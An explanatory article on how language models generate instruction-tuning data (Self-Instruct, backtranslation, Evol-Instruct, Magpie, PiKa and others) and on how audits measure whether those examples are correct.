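# Quality assurance for instruction-tuning data written by language models

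## Instruction tuning and the case for letting models write the data

Instruction tuning further trains a pretrained language model on pairs of instructions and responses so that the model does what a user asks. It is one of the steps that turn a text predictor into an assistant such as ChatGPT. People used to write the examples, but since late 2022 developers have increasingly used language models, which can produce an example for about a cent or less. Developers now routinely train on datasets too large for anyone to read through, which makes it hard to verify their quality.

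### What a pretrained model does with an instruction

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text that are often whole words. During pretraining, developers feed it a very large body of text, most of it from the web, and adjust its parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that comes next. The result is a pretrained model, or base model. Pretraining handles instructions like any other text, so a base model treats an instruction as a passage to continue.

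OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) traced much of the unhelpful output of its GPT-3 model to this mismatch between predicting the next word and doing the user's task. In OpenAI's example, GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. It responded with similar requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at the company, described the behaviour in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) as an attempt to "guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". A webpage that starts with such a request may well be a list of exercises.

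The same mismatch affects correctness. Good textbooks include wrong answers so that the author can explain the mistakes. A base model may therefore continue a question with a wrong answer and still be predicting text well, as Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) point out in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*.

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, compared the base model Llama-2-7B with an instruction-tuned version of itself, using another language model to pick the better response to each prompt. The base model won 2.4% of the time, where 50% would mean parity.

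That contrast is less clear for recent models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the developers of this open model family deliberately put instruction data into midtraining, a late stage of base-model training. A growing number of mainstream models do the same, according to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025). *FineInstructions* (2026) goes further and replaces ordinary pretraining text with synthetic instruction data. A current "base" model may therefore have had a good deal of instruction tuning already, and the gain from adding more depends on how much it has had.

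### An example, and what training does with it

An example has two or three parts. This one comes from Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *SELF-INSTRUCT*, who had GPT-3 write it:

- The instruction: "Given a word, find out its length and its number of vowels."
- An optional input, which is the material to work on: the word "hello".
- The response: "Length = 5, Number of vowels = 2".

The distinction between instruction and input is loose. "Write an essay about school safety" is a complete instruction, but a developer could also split it into a general instruction and an input, the topic. Of the 82,439 examples that Wang and colleagues collected, 35,878 had no input.

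Before training, developers join the parts into one sequence, with one marker where the user's text begins and another where the response begins. Supervised fine-tuning then continues the next-token training of the base model on these sequences, usually with one change: only the tokens of the response count. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, write the standard loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, in this form:

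$$
L = -\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}|R_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{|R_i|}\log p\left(r_{i,j}\mid P_i,\, r_{i,1},\dots,r_{i,j-1}\right)
$$

Here *N* is the number of examples, *P<sub>i</sub>* is the prompt of example *i* (its instruction plus any input), *r<sub>i,j</sub>* is the *j*-th token of its response, and |*R<sub>i</sub>*| is the number of tokens in that response. The formula takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually comes next, and averages over all response tokens. Barolo (2026) describes this quantity as surprise in *From Tokens To Agents*. A token given probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one given 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the surprise.

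The formula does not measure whether a response is true. If the response had said that "hello" has 3 vowels instead of 2, the same procedure would have made "3" more likely. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate whatever responses the dataset contains, so any checking has to happen outside the loss.

The choice of loss also affects how good a dataset looks. Chatterjee and colleagues tried 35 ways of weighting prompt and response tokens on each of 15 combinations of base model and dataset. The standard weighting never gave the best average score, and the best weighting for each combination beat it by 6.55% on average. That figure somewhat overstates the gain, because the researchers picked the best weightings after seeing the benchmark scores. Still, a comparison of two datasets means little unless the training recipe stays the same.

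A model may learn less from such examples than one would expect. Hewitt and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 1,030 responses with the instructions deleted, and the resulting model won 43.3% of comparisons against the normally tuned version. Training only on poems still gave a win rate of about 23%, though training on chess games gave no improvement. They also found that the untuned model rated an instruction's own response as more likely than a response to a different instruction about 80% of the time. Models seem to gain much of the ability to match answers to requests during pretraining, and tuning brings it out. This would help explain why a dataset with many flawed responses can still produce a useful assistant.

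### Why developers turned to models

People wrote the best-known early dataset. For InstructGPT, the tuned successor to GPT-3, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through a screening test to write responses to about 13,000 training prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The work is slow because, as Wang and colleagues observe, writers need both the imagination to come up with new tasks and the expertise to solve them.

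Few prices for human-written responses have been published, but there is a fair estimate for the easier job of picking the better of two responses. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of this human preference data at about $1.30 per item, based on an earlier project's crowdwork bill of at least $60,000. Writing a full response presumably costs more. The paper's own pipeline, in which one model wrote the conversations and another picked the better response, cost between one and two cents per item.

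Instruction data written by models costs even less. Wang and colleagues spent about $600 on their 82,439 examples. A few months later, Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) obtained 52,000 for less than $500. *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction* (2025) estimates a cost of $38.57 for about 100,000 examples, or roughly 26 for a cent.

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether cheaper synthetic data trains worse models by spending equal sums on human and synthetic preference data for three base models. Synthetic data gave most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars, and human data never did better at the same budget. On general helpfulness, human data surpassed the best synthetic result only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. On summarization, it never matched the best synthetic result at any budget tested on all three models. A language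 model judged which responses were better, so these results apply to human readers only to the extent that its choices match theirs.

Human-written data were also narrow. Many of the early public collections recast existing research tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of a review, as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on two of these collections, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. On prompts from paying customers, their labelers clearly preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of the tuned models. Letting a model write the tasks promised more variety. In Wang and colleagues' Self-Instruct, a model extends a small set of human-written examples. In backtranslation, a model writes an instruction to fit an existing text. These methods may not actually add variety, however. Wang and colleagues themselves suspected that the gains were larger for the kinds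 of task most frequent in the generator's pretraining text.

The doubt has not slowed adoption of model-written data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the breakdown of the 2.1 million examples used for Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning, of which 7,132 come from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Another component has about 200,000 examples of a model using software tools. Ettinger and colleagues had OpenAI models write every part of these examples: the user's request, the assistant's messages, and the tools' replies, which were made up without running any tools.

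### From one example to a benchmark score

Suppose the generator, the model that writes the training data, produced an item like the vowel-counting one for Alpaca. Alpaca's generator was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which Stanford researchers prompted with samples from 175 human-written seed examples. The item would be one of about 52,000 in the dataset.

The tuned model is the one that developers train on the data. Stanford used Meta's LLaMA. Chatterjee and colleagues later tuned five base models, including Mistral-7B, on a filtered version of the same dataset. When training reaches the vowel item, the loss is high on any response token to which Mistral-7B assigned a low probability, and a small change to the parameters makes that token more likely. This happens twice, because Chatterjee and colleagues went through the whole dataset two times, and the item is not used after that.

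Chatterjee and colleagues scored the tuned model on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a fixed benchmark, meaning a published, unchanging set of test prompts with a fixed scoring rule. GPT-4o-mini served as the judge, a language model used to score responses. It compared each of the tuned model's responses with one from text-davinci-003. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge picked the tuned model's response.

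This process doesn't require anyone to check the number of vowels in "hello". A wrong count in the training data would probably not change the win rate, because one item in 52,000 moves the parameters very little and the test prompts may never require counting vowels. Also, text-davinci-003 both generated the training data and served as the opponent in the test, and another OpenAI model judged the comparison.

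### Alignment, and four claims that are easy to confuse

Ouyang and colleagues presented InstructGPT as a step towards alignment. They wanted a model that acts on its users' intentions, including unstated ones, and they called a model aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. They acknowledged that their procedure fitted GPT-3 to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and themselves.

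A working definition close to theirs is that an aligned model behaves as its developers and users intend, honestly and without causing harm, including in situations that no test covers. The last condition is the hardest to meet, and following instructions is not enough to meet it. OpenAI warned at the time that training models to follow instructions could make them easier to misuse, since a harmful request is also an instruction.

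Writers on training data often say that a dataset is of high quality, and the phrase settles very little. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, finds no agreed definition: most studies mean correctness, while some count diversity as well. Behind a sentence such as "this is good instruction data" there may be any of four claims:

1. The examples are correct: the instructions make sense and the responses are right.
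2. Training on them helps: a given base model, under a fixed recipe, gets better at what people ask of it.
3. Benchmark scores rise.
4. The model is aligned.

Correct examples don't always help a model, because they may teach it nothing new or disturb something it already does well. In experiments by Banerjee and colleagues, tuning the base model Qwen-2.5-7B on 230 human-labelled summarization examples cut its win rate from 0.41 to 0.20, and it took about 6,000 examples to restore the original rate. No one had verified every summary, so this evidence is only suggestive. A dataset with many flawed examples can still improve a model. Wang and colleagues judged only 54% of a sample of their examples valid in every part, yet tuning on the full set raised GPT-3's score on a collection of research tasks from 6.8 to 39.9.

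Training can improve a model without raising its benchmark score, because the benchmark may not test what improved. When Wang and colleagues varied the amount of training data, the score on the benchmark's research tasks levelled off after several hundred instructions, but human raters of responses to everyday requests kept seeing improvement up to about 16,000 instructions.

A higher benchmark score does not make a model aligned, because a benchmark samples a few situations and alignment concerns all of them. Raising one benchmark score can even lower another. Ettinger and colleagues applied reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards good outputs, using only data for IFEval, a benchmark that tests whether models follow instructions in ways a program can check. AlpacaEval scores fell as IFEval scores rose.

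## How models write instruction data

The main difference between Self-Instruct and instruction backtranslation is that a model writes the responses in Self-Instruct, while backtranslation uses passages that people published on the web. Most later methods change some step of these two procedures. All of these methods include automatic checks, which mainly test whether an example is new and whether it reads like an assistant's answer, but very few of the checks test whether the answer is correct.

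### Self-Instruct

Wang and colleagues and others in their lab wrote the 175 tasks of the seed set, each with one instruction and one worked example. In 25 of them the response is one of a few fixed labels, such as "positive" or "negative"; these are classification tasks. The generator was GPT-3, a base model, so every prompt had to look like a document that a new example would naturally continue. The procedure has four steps:

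1. GPT-3 writes new instructions. The prompt begins "Come up with a series of tasks:" and lists eight instructions, six from the seed set and two that GPT-3 wrote earlier. It breaks off at "Task 9:", and GPT-3 continues the list as far as Task 15. The two generated instructions are there to increase variety.
2. GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction is a classification task. The prompt first shows 31 seed instructions with the right answer, 12 of them yes and 19 no.
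3. GPT-3 writes the rest of the example. For most tasks it writes the input first and then the response. On classification tasks this order gave lopsided data: when the task was to detect grammar errors, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences. For these tasks it instead writes the possible labels first, and then an input to match each label.
4. A program filters the results. It rejects an instruction that overlaps too much with one already in the pool, is too long or too short, or mentions things like images and graphs, which a text model can't process. It also removes duplicate examples, responses that merely repeat the input, and examples that have the same input but different responses.

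Instructions that pass the filters join the pool, and the cycle repeats. Wang and colleagues ended with 52,445 instructions, of which 11,584 were classification tasks. Because one instruction can have several inputs, the dataset has 82,439 examples. The average instruction has about 16 words and the average response about 19.

Of the filter's rules, only the one about conflicting responses has much to do with correctness, and it catches a mistake only when GPT-3 answers the same input in two different ways. Two of the invalid examples that Wang and colleagues print break none of the rules. GPT-3 responded to the instruction "What is your salary?" with a few lines of Python code. Given six rows of numbers and asked to find the candidate with the highest salary, it answered "Highest salary".

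### What the overlap filter catches

The filter measures overlap with ROUGE-L, a score that researchers originally used to compare summaries. It looks for the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has *L* words, the new instruction has *m* words and the old one has *n*, then

$$
P=\frac{L}{m},\qquad R=\frac{L}{n},\qquad \text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2L}{m+n}
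$$

The score runs from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (identical texts). A new instruction enters the pool only if it scores below 0.7 against every instruction already there.

Suppose the pool contains the vowel-counting instruction, "Given a word, find out its length and its number of vowels", which has 12 words. Here is how three possible newcomers would fare:

| New instruction | *m* | *L* | ROUGE-L | Result |
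|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given a word, find its length and number of vowels. | 10 | 10 | 20/22 = 0.91 | Rejected |
| Given a word, find out its length and its number of consonants. | 12 | 11 | 22/24 = 0.92 | Rejected |
| Count the letters and vowels in this word. | 8 | 2 | 4/20 = 0.20 | Accepted |

The filter is meant to reject new instructions like the first, which is the old instruction with two words missing. But it also rejects the consonant instruction, which describes a different task, and accepts a paraphrase of an instruction already in the pool. The 52,445 instructions therefore have distinct wordings, but they probably cover fewer distinct tasks.

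Wang and colleagues found some evidence that model-written instructions are varied. The 20 most common main verbs, each with its four most common objects, account for only 14% of the instructions. However, they could identify a verb and object in only about half of the instructions, so this figure is a rough measure of variety.

### Instruction backtranslation

*Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu et al., 2023) takes its idea from machine translation, where researchers enlarge a training set by collecting human-written sentences in the target language and having a model translate them back into the source language. The text that the final model learns to produce, which in instruction data is the response, is therefore written by people.

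The method assumes that some human-written text on the web would make excellent responses to user instructions, and that a model can guess those instructions well enough to make good training pairs.

Li and colleagues started with 3,200 examples from OpenAssistant, a collection written by volunteers, and kept only English responses that human raters had ranked best. They used these examples to train two versions of the base model LLaMA. The forward model learned to write a response to an instruction, and the backward model learned *p*(*x*|*y*), the probability of an instruction *x* given a response *y*.

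Next they took 502,133 passages from ClueWeb, a large collection of web pages. Each passage was the text under a heading and was 600 to 3,000 characters long. The backward model wrote an instruction for each passage. For one on the Asscher, baguette and emerald cuts, it wrote "List the most popular diamond cuts in the Art Deco era."

Some pairs fit less well. In one, a sports-coaching business describes its own programmes. The backward model wrote an instruction in which a fictional owner asks what to put in a handout for parents. The passage might work as the handout, but it doesn't give advice on what to include in one.

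The forward model therefore rated every pair on a five-point scale, and Li and colleagues kept those that scored at least 4.5. They trained a second forward model on these pairs and the seed examples, then used it to rate all the candidates again. This second round left 41,821 pairs, about one in twelve of the candidates. They trained the final model on these and the seed examples.

Li and colleagues tagged every example to distinguish seed data from web data. Seed examples carried the sentence "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant", and web examples carried "Answer with knowledge from web search". At test time, giving the model both tags worked better than giving it only the first or neither.

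The rating is the only check on whether a response suits its instruction. Under its rubric, responses that are incomplete, vague or off-topic get the lowest score, and helpful text that reads like a blog post gets a middling one. A response gets the top score of 5 if it is well organised, shows expert knowledge and seems written by an assistant for this particular user. The rubric does not cover factual accuracy, so a confident, tidy response with a wrong date could still score 5.

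The raters also applied the rubric poorly. One of the researchers labelled 250 pairs by hand and judged a fifth of them to be of high quality. Of the pairs that the first forward model selected, 44% were of high quality, but it found only 9% of all the high-quality pairs. Of the second model's selections, 52% were of high quality, which is much better than chance, and it found 44% of the high-quality pairs. Of GPT-4's selections from the same 250 pairs, 88% were of high quality, and it found 92% of the high-quality pairs.

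Even this weak selection mattered, since adding more unselected pairs did not improve the tuned model. The two procedures also introduce different mistakes. In Self-Instruct, the generator can make up a fact, while in backtranslation, a false statement in a response comes from whoever wrote the web page.

### Making instructions harder

People tend to write easy instructions, because hard ones take expertise and effort. *WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, in which a model rewrites existing instructions to make them harder. The process started with Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and ran for four rounds. In each round, ChatGPT received every instruction with one of six prompts, picked at random. Five of the prompts are for making an instruction harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, making it more concrete, requiring more steps of reasoning, or attaching more complicated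 input such as a block of data. To raise the difficulty gradually, these prompts specify a version only "a bit harder", and the one for adding constraints allows just 10 to 20 extra words. The sixth prompt is for writing a brand-new, rarer instruction in the same field. ChatGPT then answers the new instruction.

Four rules identify failed rewrites:

- ChatGPT judges that the new instruction adds nothing to the old one.
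- The response contains the word "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words, which often means that the model could not cope.
- The response consists only of punctuation and very common words.
- The new instruction includes phrases from the rewriting prompt, such as "given prompt".

None of these rules tests whether the answer is right, which matters more as the questions get harder. The second rule may even do some harm, because it removes short apologies, which are sometimes the honest response to a question the generator can't answer, and keeps confident wrong answers.

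The rules also reject very few rewrites. Four rounds on 52,000 instructions can produce at most 208,000 rewrites, or 260,000 instructions including the originals. The finished set had about 250,000, so roughly 19 out of 20 rewrites must have passed.

Repeated rewriting can also move an instruction away from its original subject. *A Preliminary Study of the Intrinsic Relationship between Complexity and Alignment* (2023) compared Evol-Instruct's deepening prompt with Tree-Instruct, which adds a set number of elements to the original instruction. GPT-4 judged that Tree-Instruct stayed closer to the original in 63% of cases. An instruction that drifts may still be good, but it may be easier than the number of rewrites suggests.

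Another limitation is that experts have to devise the rewriting prompts, and prompts for one field don't suit another. Asking for a more efficient algorithm makes a programming task harder but makes no sense for casual conversation. In *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024), the model itself lists ways to complicate a given instruction, plans the rewrite and carries it out. It then reviews the rewritten instruction and corrects anything unreasonable, but it doesn't check the response.

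### Sampling instructions from a tuned model

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) generates instructions without a seed set. An instruction-tuned model takes input in the same format as its training sequences, called the chat template, which begins with a marker that opens the user's turn. Xu and colleagues gave Llama-3-Instruct only that marker, and the model wrote a user's request because that is what normally follows. The model picks its words partly at random, so each repetition gives a different request. They then put each request in the full template and called the model again to get a response.

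Xu and colleagues report that the method gives good instructions even from models tuned with a loss that counts only response tokens. This is odd, because such a loss never directly trains a model to write the user's side. The researchers suspect that these models retain some memory of the instructions they saw, but leave the question open.

The method takes little compute. Xu and colleagues used the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3-Instruct to produce 4 million instructions with responses. For a set of 3 million from the smaller model, writing the instructions took 1.55 hours on four graphics processors, and writing the responses took 50 hours.

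Xu and colleagues attach measurements to the examples and let developers set their own filters. Llama-3-8B-Instruct rates the quality and difficulty of each instruction. A reward model, trained to predict which responses people prefer, scores each response. To help find near-duplicates, another model turns each instruction into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings, and a program measures the distance from each list to its nearest neighbour. This should catch many of the paraphrases that ROUGE-L misses. A safety classifier flagged less than 1% of the data as potentially harmful.

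These measurements cover more than Self-Instruct's rules do, but a reward model predicts which responses people prefer, and people can prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one. This problem matters particularly for this dataset because more than half the tasks in the set from the larger model are requests for information, where a response with wrong facts is of little use.

### Rewriting web text

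Backtranslation uses web passages as they are, and few passages read like an assistant's answer. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, therefore added a rewriting step. They followed the original method on Dolma, an open collection of web text, and kept the pairs that scored 5, which made up 13.6% of the pool. Llama-2-70B-chat then rewrote each response, given the instruction and the original passage. They prompted the model to copy text where possible and to try not to add new facts.

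The model did not always comply. One passage was a single sentence in which Apple announced that it had completed its purchase of the music app Shazam. The instruction asked for a press release, and the rewritten version contains enthusiastic quotations from the chief executives of both companies that do not appear in the passage. Because the rating comes before the rewriting, the procedure never checks the text that a model eventually trains on. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting could introduce false statements, but they leave fact-checking to future work.

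They used MAUVE, a score of how similar two collections of text are, to measure how far the rewriting moved the text from its source. A score near 1 means the two collections are almost indistinguishable. For reference, they had Llama-2-70B-chat answer the same instructions without seeing the web passages. The original passages scored 0.03 against these answers and the rewritten ones scored 0.34, so rewriting moves the responses part of the way towards what the model would have written unaided. The rewritten responses are somewhat less varied in wording than the web originals, but still much more varied than responses taken straight from a model.

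*Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction* goes further and drops the rating step. Its method, WebR, uses a web page in one of two roles:

- In two thirds of cases the page becomes part of the instruction. A model writes a request to rework the page, for example into a 200-word summary with headings, and then carries it out.
- In the remaining third the page serves as a source for the response. A model guesses an instruction that the page would answer and responds without consulting the page. It then revises its response using the page.

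The pages come mostly from a general web crawl, with 15% each from mathematical text and GitHub. Half the time, the model works with only part of the page. To vary the instructions further, a model first writes a persona for each page, which is a short description of a person who might be interested in it.

The main filter is MinHash, a fast method of estimating how many short word sequences two texts share. It removes instructions that are too similar to others but, like ROUGE-L, can miss paraphrases. It is not applied to the responses. When the instruction includes a page, a reader could easily check the response against it, but the method does not include this step.

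### Concentrating on difficult prompts

The methods described so far aim for large datasets. Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue in *PiKa* that a model learns more from a small set of difficult examples than from a large set of easy ones. To build their dataset of 30,000 examples, they gave GPT-4o a persona, such as a specialist in medicine or engineering, and had it write an instruction that requires expert knowledge. GPT-4o then wrote several responses to each instruction, and a reward model picked the best.

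A typical Magpie instruction asks for a poem about the beauty of the ocean, while a typical PiKa instruction asks for an analysis of how sanctions and oil prices affected the Russian economy in 2015, including inflation, food prices and the risk of a run on the banks. On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-4o rated the difficulty of PiKa's instructions at 7.39 on average, against 2.65 for Magpie's larger-model set. However, PiKa's instructions are somewhat less varied in meaning, with an average distance to the nearest neighbour of 0.497, against 0.598 for Magpie.

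Unusually, one of PiKa's checks does cover correctness. GPT-4o rated the quality of each pair, with accuracy as the first criterion, and the average was 9.57 out of 10. But GPT-4o was rating its own responses, and a model that gets a fact wrong when writing may well get it wrong again when grading. The grading prompt also allows only a single number as output, which leaves no room to work through the claims in a response that averages 5,300 characters. Yin and colleagues repeated the ratings with two of Google's Gemini models, which also rated PiKa as much harder than Magpie and slightly better in quality. This makes it less likely that the results came from GPT-4o favouring its own responses, but it doesn't show that the facts are right.

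The reward model's selections may partly reflect length. Yin and colleagues examined 5,000 prompts with five candidate responses each and found that the reward model selected the longest candidate 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. However, the selected responses were only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones.

The quality of difficult instruction data also depends heavily on the generator. When Llama-3-70B-Instruct replaced GPT-4o at the same level of difficulty, the average quality rating fell from 9.57 to 7.01, and the tuned model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 31% to under 15%. A model that generates good data for easy topics, such as poems about the ocean, may not do so for harder ones, such as economic history. The same is presumably true of a model that checks the answers.

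### Model-written data in current training

The early datasets are still in use. *AutoIndexer* (2026), a study of models that can write text out of order, used a training mixture that includes Alpaca, two Evol-Instruct sets, UltraChat (another synthetic collection) and the human-written Dolly. Newer synthetic sets are also in use. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) drew half of its 200,000 training conversations from an NVIDIA chat dataset of synthetic dialogues.

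Models almost certainly wrote at least half of the response text in the data pool described in *Jais 3* (2026). The paper presents an Arabic-centred model whose developers drew 22.2 million examples from the pool for supervised fine-tuning. The pool contains 174.4 billion tokens, most of them in responses. About half of the response tokens are reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer, and people do not write billions of tokens of such working. The model-written share is probably much higher than half, because the same model usually writes the answer after a trace, and datasets with at least some traces supply 98.2% of the pool's examples.

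Reasoning traces give the checks more text to cover, but the checks can still be very simple. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an open model tuned on about 10 million documents, reports that traces from OpenAI's GPT-OSS sometimes contained phrases such as "Now to answer as ChatGPT". The developers removed these with a plain text search, which can't detect mistakes in the reasoning.

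## Whether the examples are correct

Automatic filters rarely test correctness, so to learn how many of their examples are right, developers need an audit, in which someone reads a random sample and marks each example. The best-known audit found that just over half of the Self-Instruct examples were right in every part. Newer datasets have done better, but their auditors checked different things, often on samples too small for close comparisons.

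### What counts as correct

An example is correct if its instruction makes sense, its input suits the instruction and its response is right. An example can fail one of these tests and pass another. Wang and colleagues print a faulty example that asks the model to find out whether it has friends who enjoy football or chess. Their annotator rejected the instruction but accepted the response, a short function that searches a list of friends.

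Deciding which fields of an example are wrong can be hard. For *Unnatural Instructions*, Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) had an OpenAI model write a large dataset from only 15 human-written examples. One instruction mentions a supplied list of countries and their capitals, to be used with some clues, but the input contains only the clue "This capital city is on two different continents". The response is "Istanbul, Turkey". Honovich and colleagues marked the example incorrect because of the input but defended the response, since Istanbul lies in both Europe and Asia. However, the capital of Turkey is Ankara, so the response is at best partly correct.

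Fluent writing makes such mistakes easy to miss. One example that Wang and colleagues list as valid in every field is a paragraph explaining how to tie shoelaces. It is clear and grammatical, but it ends by telling the reader to wrap the lace around the shoe several times and tuck in the loose end. A beginner who followed these instructions would probably fail to tie the shoe.

Correctness also differs from difficulty. Counting the vowels in "hello" is easy, and the response was right. A response to a hard question can also be right, but an auditor needs much longer to confirm it. Many instructions, such as a request for a story, have no single right answer, so the auditor can only judge whether the response is acceptable, which depends more on the auditor. Even a perfect audit would miss some traits that a generator passes on through its data, because no reader can see them.

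### The Self-Instruct audit

Wang and colleagues drew 200 of their 52,445 instructions at random and took one example of each. One of the researchers marked every field. Roy, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *REFINE-AF*, later repeated the exercise on data from three much smaller open models, with 100 instructions from each:

| Share of examples with | GPT-3 | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
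|---|---|---|---|---|
| A valid instruction | 92% | 90% | 94% | 95% |
| A suitable input | 79% | 81% | 83% | 76% |
| An acceptable response | 58% | 58% | 65% | 64% |
| All fields valid | 54% | not given | not given | not given |

The generators were good at inventing tasks but much worse at doing them. Of the 200 GPT-3 examples, 84 had an unacceptable response, while only 16 had an invalid instruction. Another eight had an acceptable response but an invalid instruction or input, so the share of examples valid in every field is lower than the share with an acceptable response.

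Honovich and colleagues got a similar result when they checked 200 of their own examples, of which 113 (56.5%) were correct. They assigned each faulty example to one category: 9 had an incomprehensible instruction, 35 had an input that did not match the task, and 43 had a wrong response. Their rate of wrong responses, 21.5%, is lower than the 42% in Wang and colleagues' audit mostly because the two groups counted errors differently. Honovich and colleagues counted an example with a bad input and a bad response once, while Wang and colleagues counted it twice.

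In both cases, people who had built the dataset judged it. The shoelace example suggests that their standard was sometimes generous, and a stricter reader might have put the share of valid Self-Instruct examples below 54%. Wang and colleagues add that most of the faulty examples were in the right format or partly correct and could still be useful for training, but usefulness is a separate question from correctness.

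Human-made datasets also contain errors, so 100% is not a realistic standard. *Donkii* (2023), a study of methods for finding errors in instruction data, gives several from Super-NaturalInstructions, which people curated by hand. In one, a woman says her depression hit her "like a brick wall", and the dataset labels the sentiment neutral. An example from Alpaca asks for a flow chart of how a web browser works but has no response.

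### What a sample of 200 can show

A different random sample of 200 would have given a somewhat different figure. The usual 95% interval for a share of 54% is

$$
0.54 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.54\times 0.46}{200}} = 0.54 \pm 0.07
$$

or about 47% to 61%. If someone drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. The audit therefore can't settle whether a majority of the examples are valid. It also can't rank Roy and colleagues' three generators, because with samples of 100 each share is uncertain by almost 10 points either way.

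To estimate a share to within three points, an auditor needs about 1,070 examples:

$$
n = \frac{1.96^2\times 0.25}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}070
$$

The 0.25 is the largest possible value of the share multiplied by one minus the share, so this sample is big enough whatever the true share is. The size of the dataset hardly affects how many examples an auditor needs, so a set of 5 million requires about as many as a set of 52,000.

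Reading that many examples is feasible but takes substantial work. For *CoachLM* (2023), experts reviewed 6,000 randomly chosen pairs from Alpaca. They excluded 1,088 as unsuitable and revised 2,301 of the rest, leaving about 44% of the 6,000 unchanged. A revision doesn't always mean that the original was wrong. The work took 129 person-days, or about 47 pairs per person per day. At that pace, 1,070 examples would take 23 person-days, although marking examples without rewriting them should be faster.

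Rare defects are a bigger problem. Suppose an auditor reads 200 examples and finds no case of a particular defect, such as dangerous medical advice. If the defect affects a share *p* of the data, the chance that a sample of 200 contains no cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>200</sup>. That chance falls to 5% only when *p* reaches about 1.5%, so the defect could still be present in about 790 of the 52,445 instructions. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a good approximation of this upper limit on *p*. A defect in one instruction in a thousand would affect about 52 instructions, and a sample of 200 would miss it 82% of the time.

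None of these calculations allow for mistakes by the annotator. Only one person marked the 200 training examples, so the audit has no measure of agreement between annotators. Wang and colleagues did measure agreement on a related task, in which two of the researchers rated tuned models' responses to 252 everyday instructions. Their agreement on whether a response was acceptable was 0.75, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is good agreement, but they still disagreed on a fair number of responses.

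### Later audits

In *DoG-Instruct*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) checked facts more directly. They trained a model to turn human-written documents into examples by keeping the useful parts and rewriting them. To compare these examples with other data, they took 50 examples from each of six datasets and required the annotator to look up evidence with a search engine. They recorded separately whether each response followed the instruction, whether it contained a factual error and whether the example was fluent.

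Instruction-following, fluency and factual accuracy need separate checks because a dataset can do well on one and poorly on another. In Alpaca-GPT-4, whose responses GPT-4 wrote, 94% of responses followed the instruction and 92% of examples were fluent, but 22% contained a factual error, so at least 16% followed the instruction and still contained an error. In an unofficial copy of the backtranslation dataset, only 48% of responses followed the instruction and 62% of examples were fluent, but just 12% contained a factual error.

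DoG-Instruct scored 96% for following instructions, 96% for fluency and 12% for factual errors. Chen and colleagues take the lower error rate as evidence that starting from human-written text reduces false statements. The idea is plausible, but the difference between 12% and 22% is only 5 examples (6 versus 11), which could easily be chance. The gap between 48% and 96% in following instructions is much too large to be chance.

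The error rates are probably too low as well. The 300 checks took about eight hours in total, or about 96 seconds each, which is too little time to verify every claim in an average DoG-Instruct response of 310 tokens.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Coder*, audited a random sample of 150 synthetic competition-style programming problems. They found that 90.0% were well defined, 87.3% had a correct solution and 87.3% had correct expected outputs for their tests. Almost all the wrong outputs (94%) came from problems that didn't specify a standard format for input and output and whose tests expected an empty answer. Wu and colleagues added a filter to remove all such cases. A sample of 150 can't find every bad example, but it can reveal a pattern that a program can then search for throughout the dataset.

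Xie and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough of these audits in *QUEST*, for a dataset they built to train models to do research on the web. Each example comes with a detailed marking scheme and often a long program that applies it. Ten annotators first practised on shared examples, after which they agreed more than 95% of the time. They then inspected 100 examples with a definite answer, and a long example could take more than an hour. They judged every final answer correct, and the other parts of these examples passed 97% to 99% of the time. In 100 open-ended examples, pass rates were between 96% and 98%.

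These high rates partly reflect how much Xie and colleagues threw away. Only 5,934 of the 17,000 generated tasks with definite answers passed the filters, and the team then discarded failed attempts at solving those tasks.

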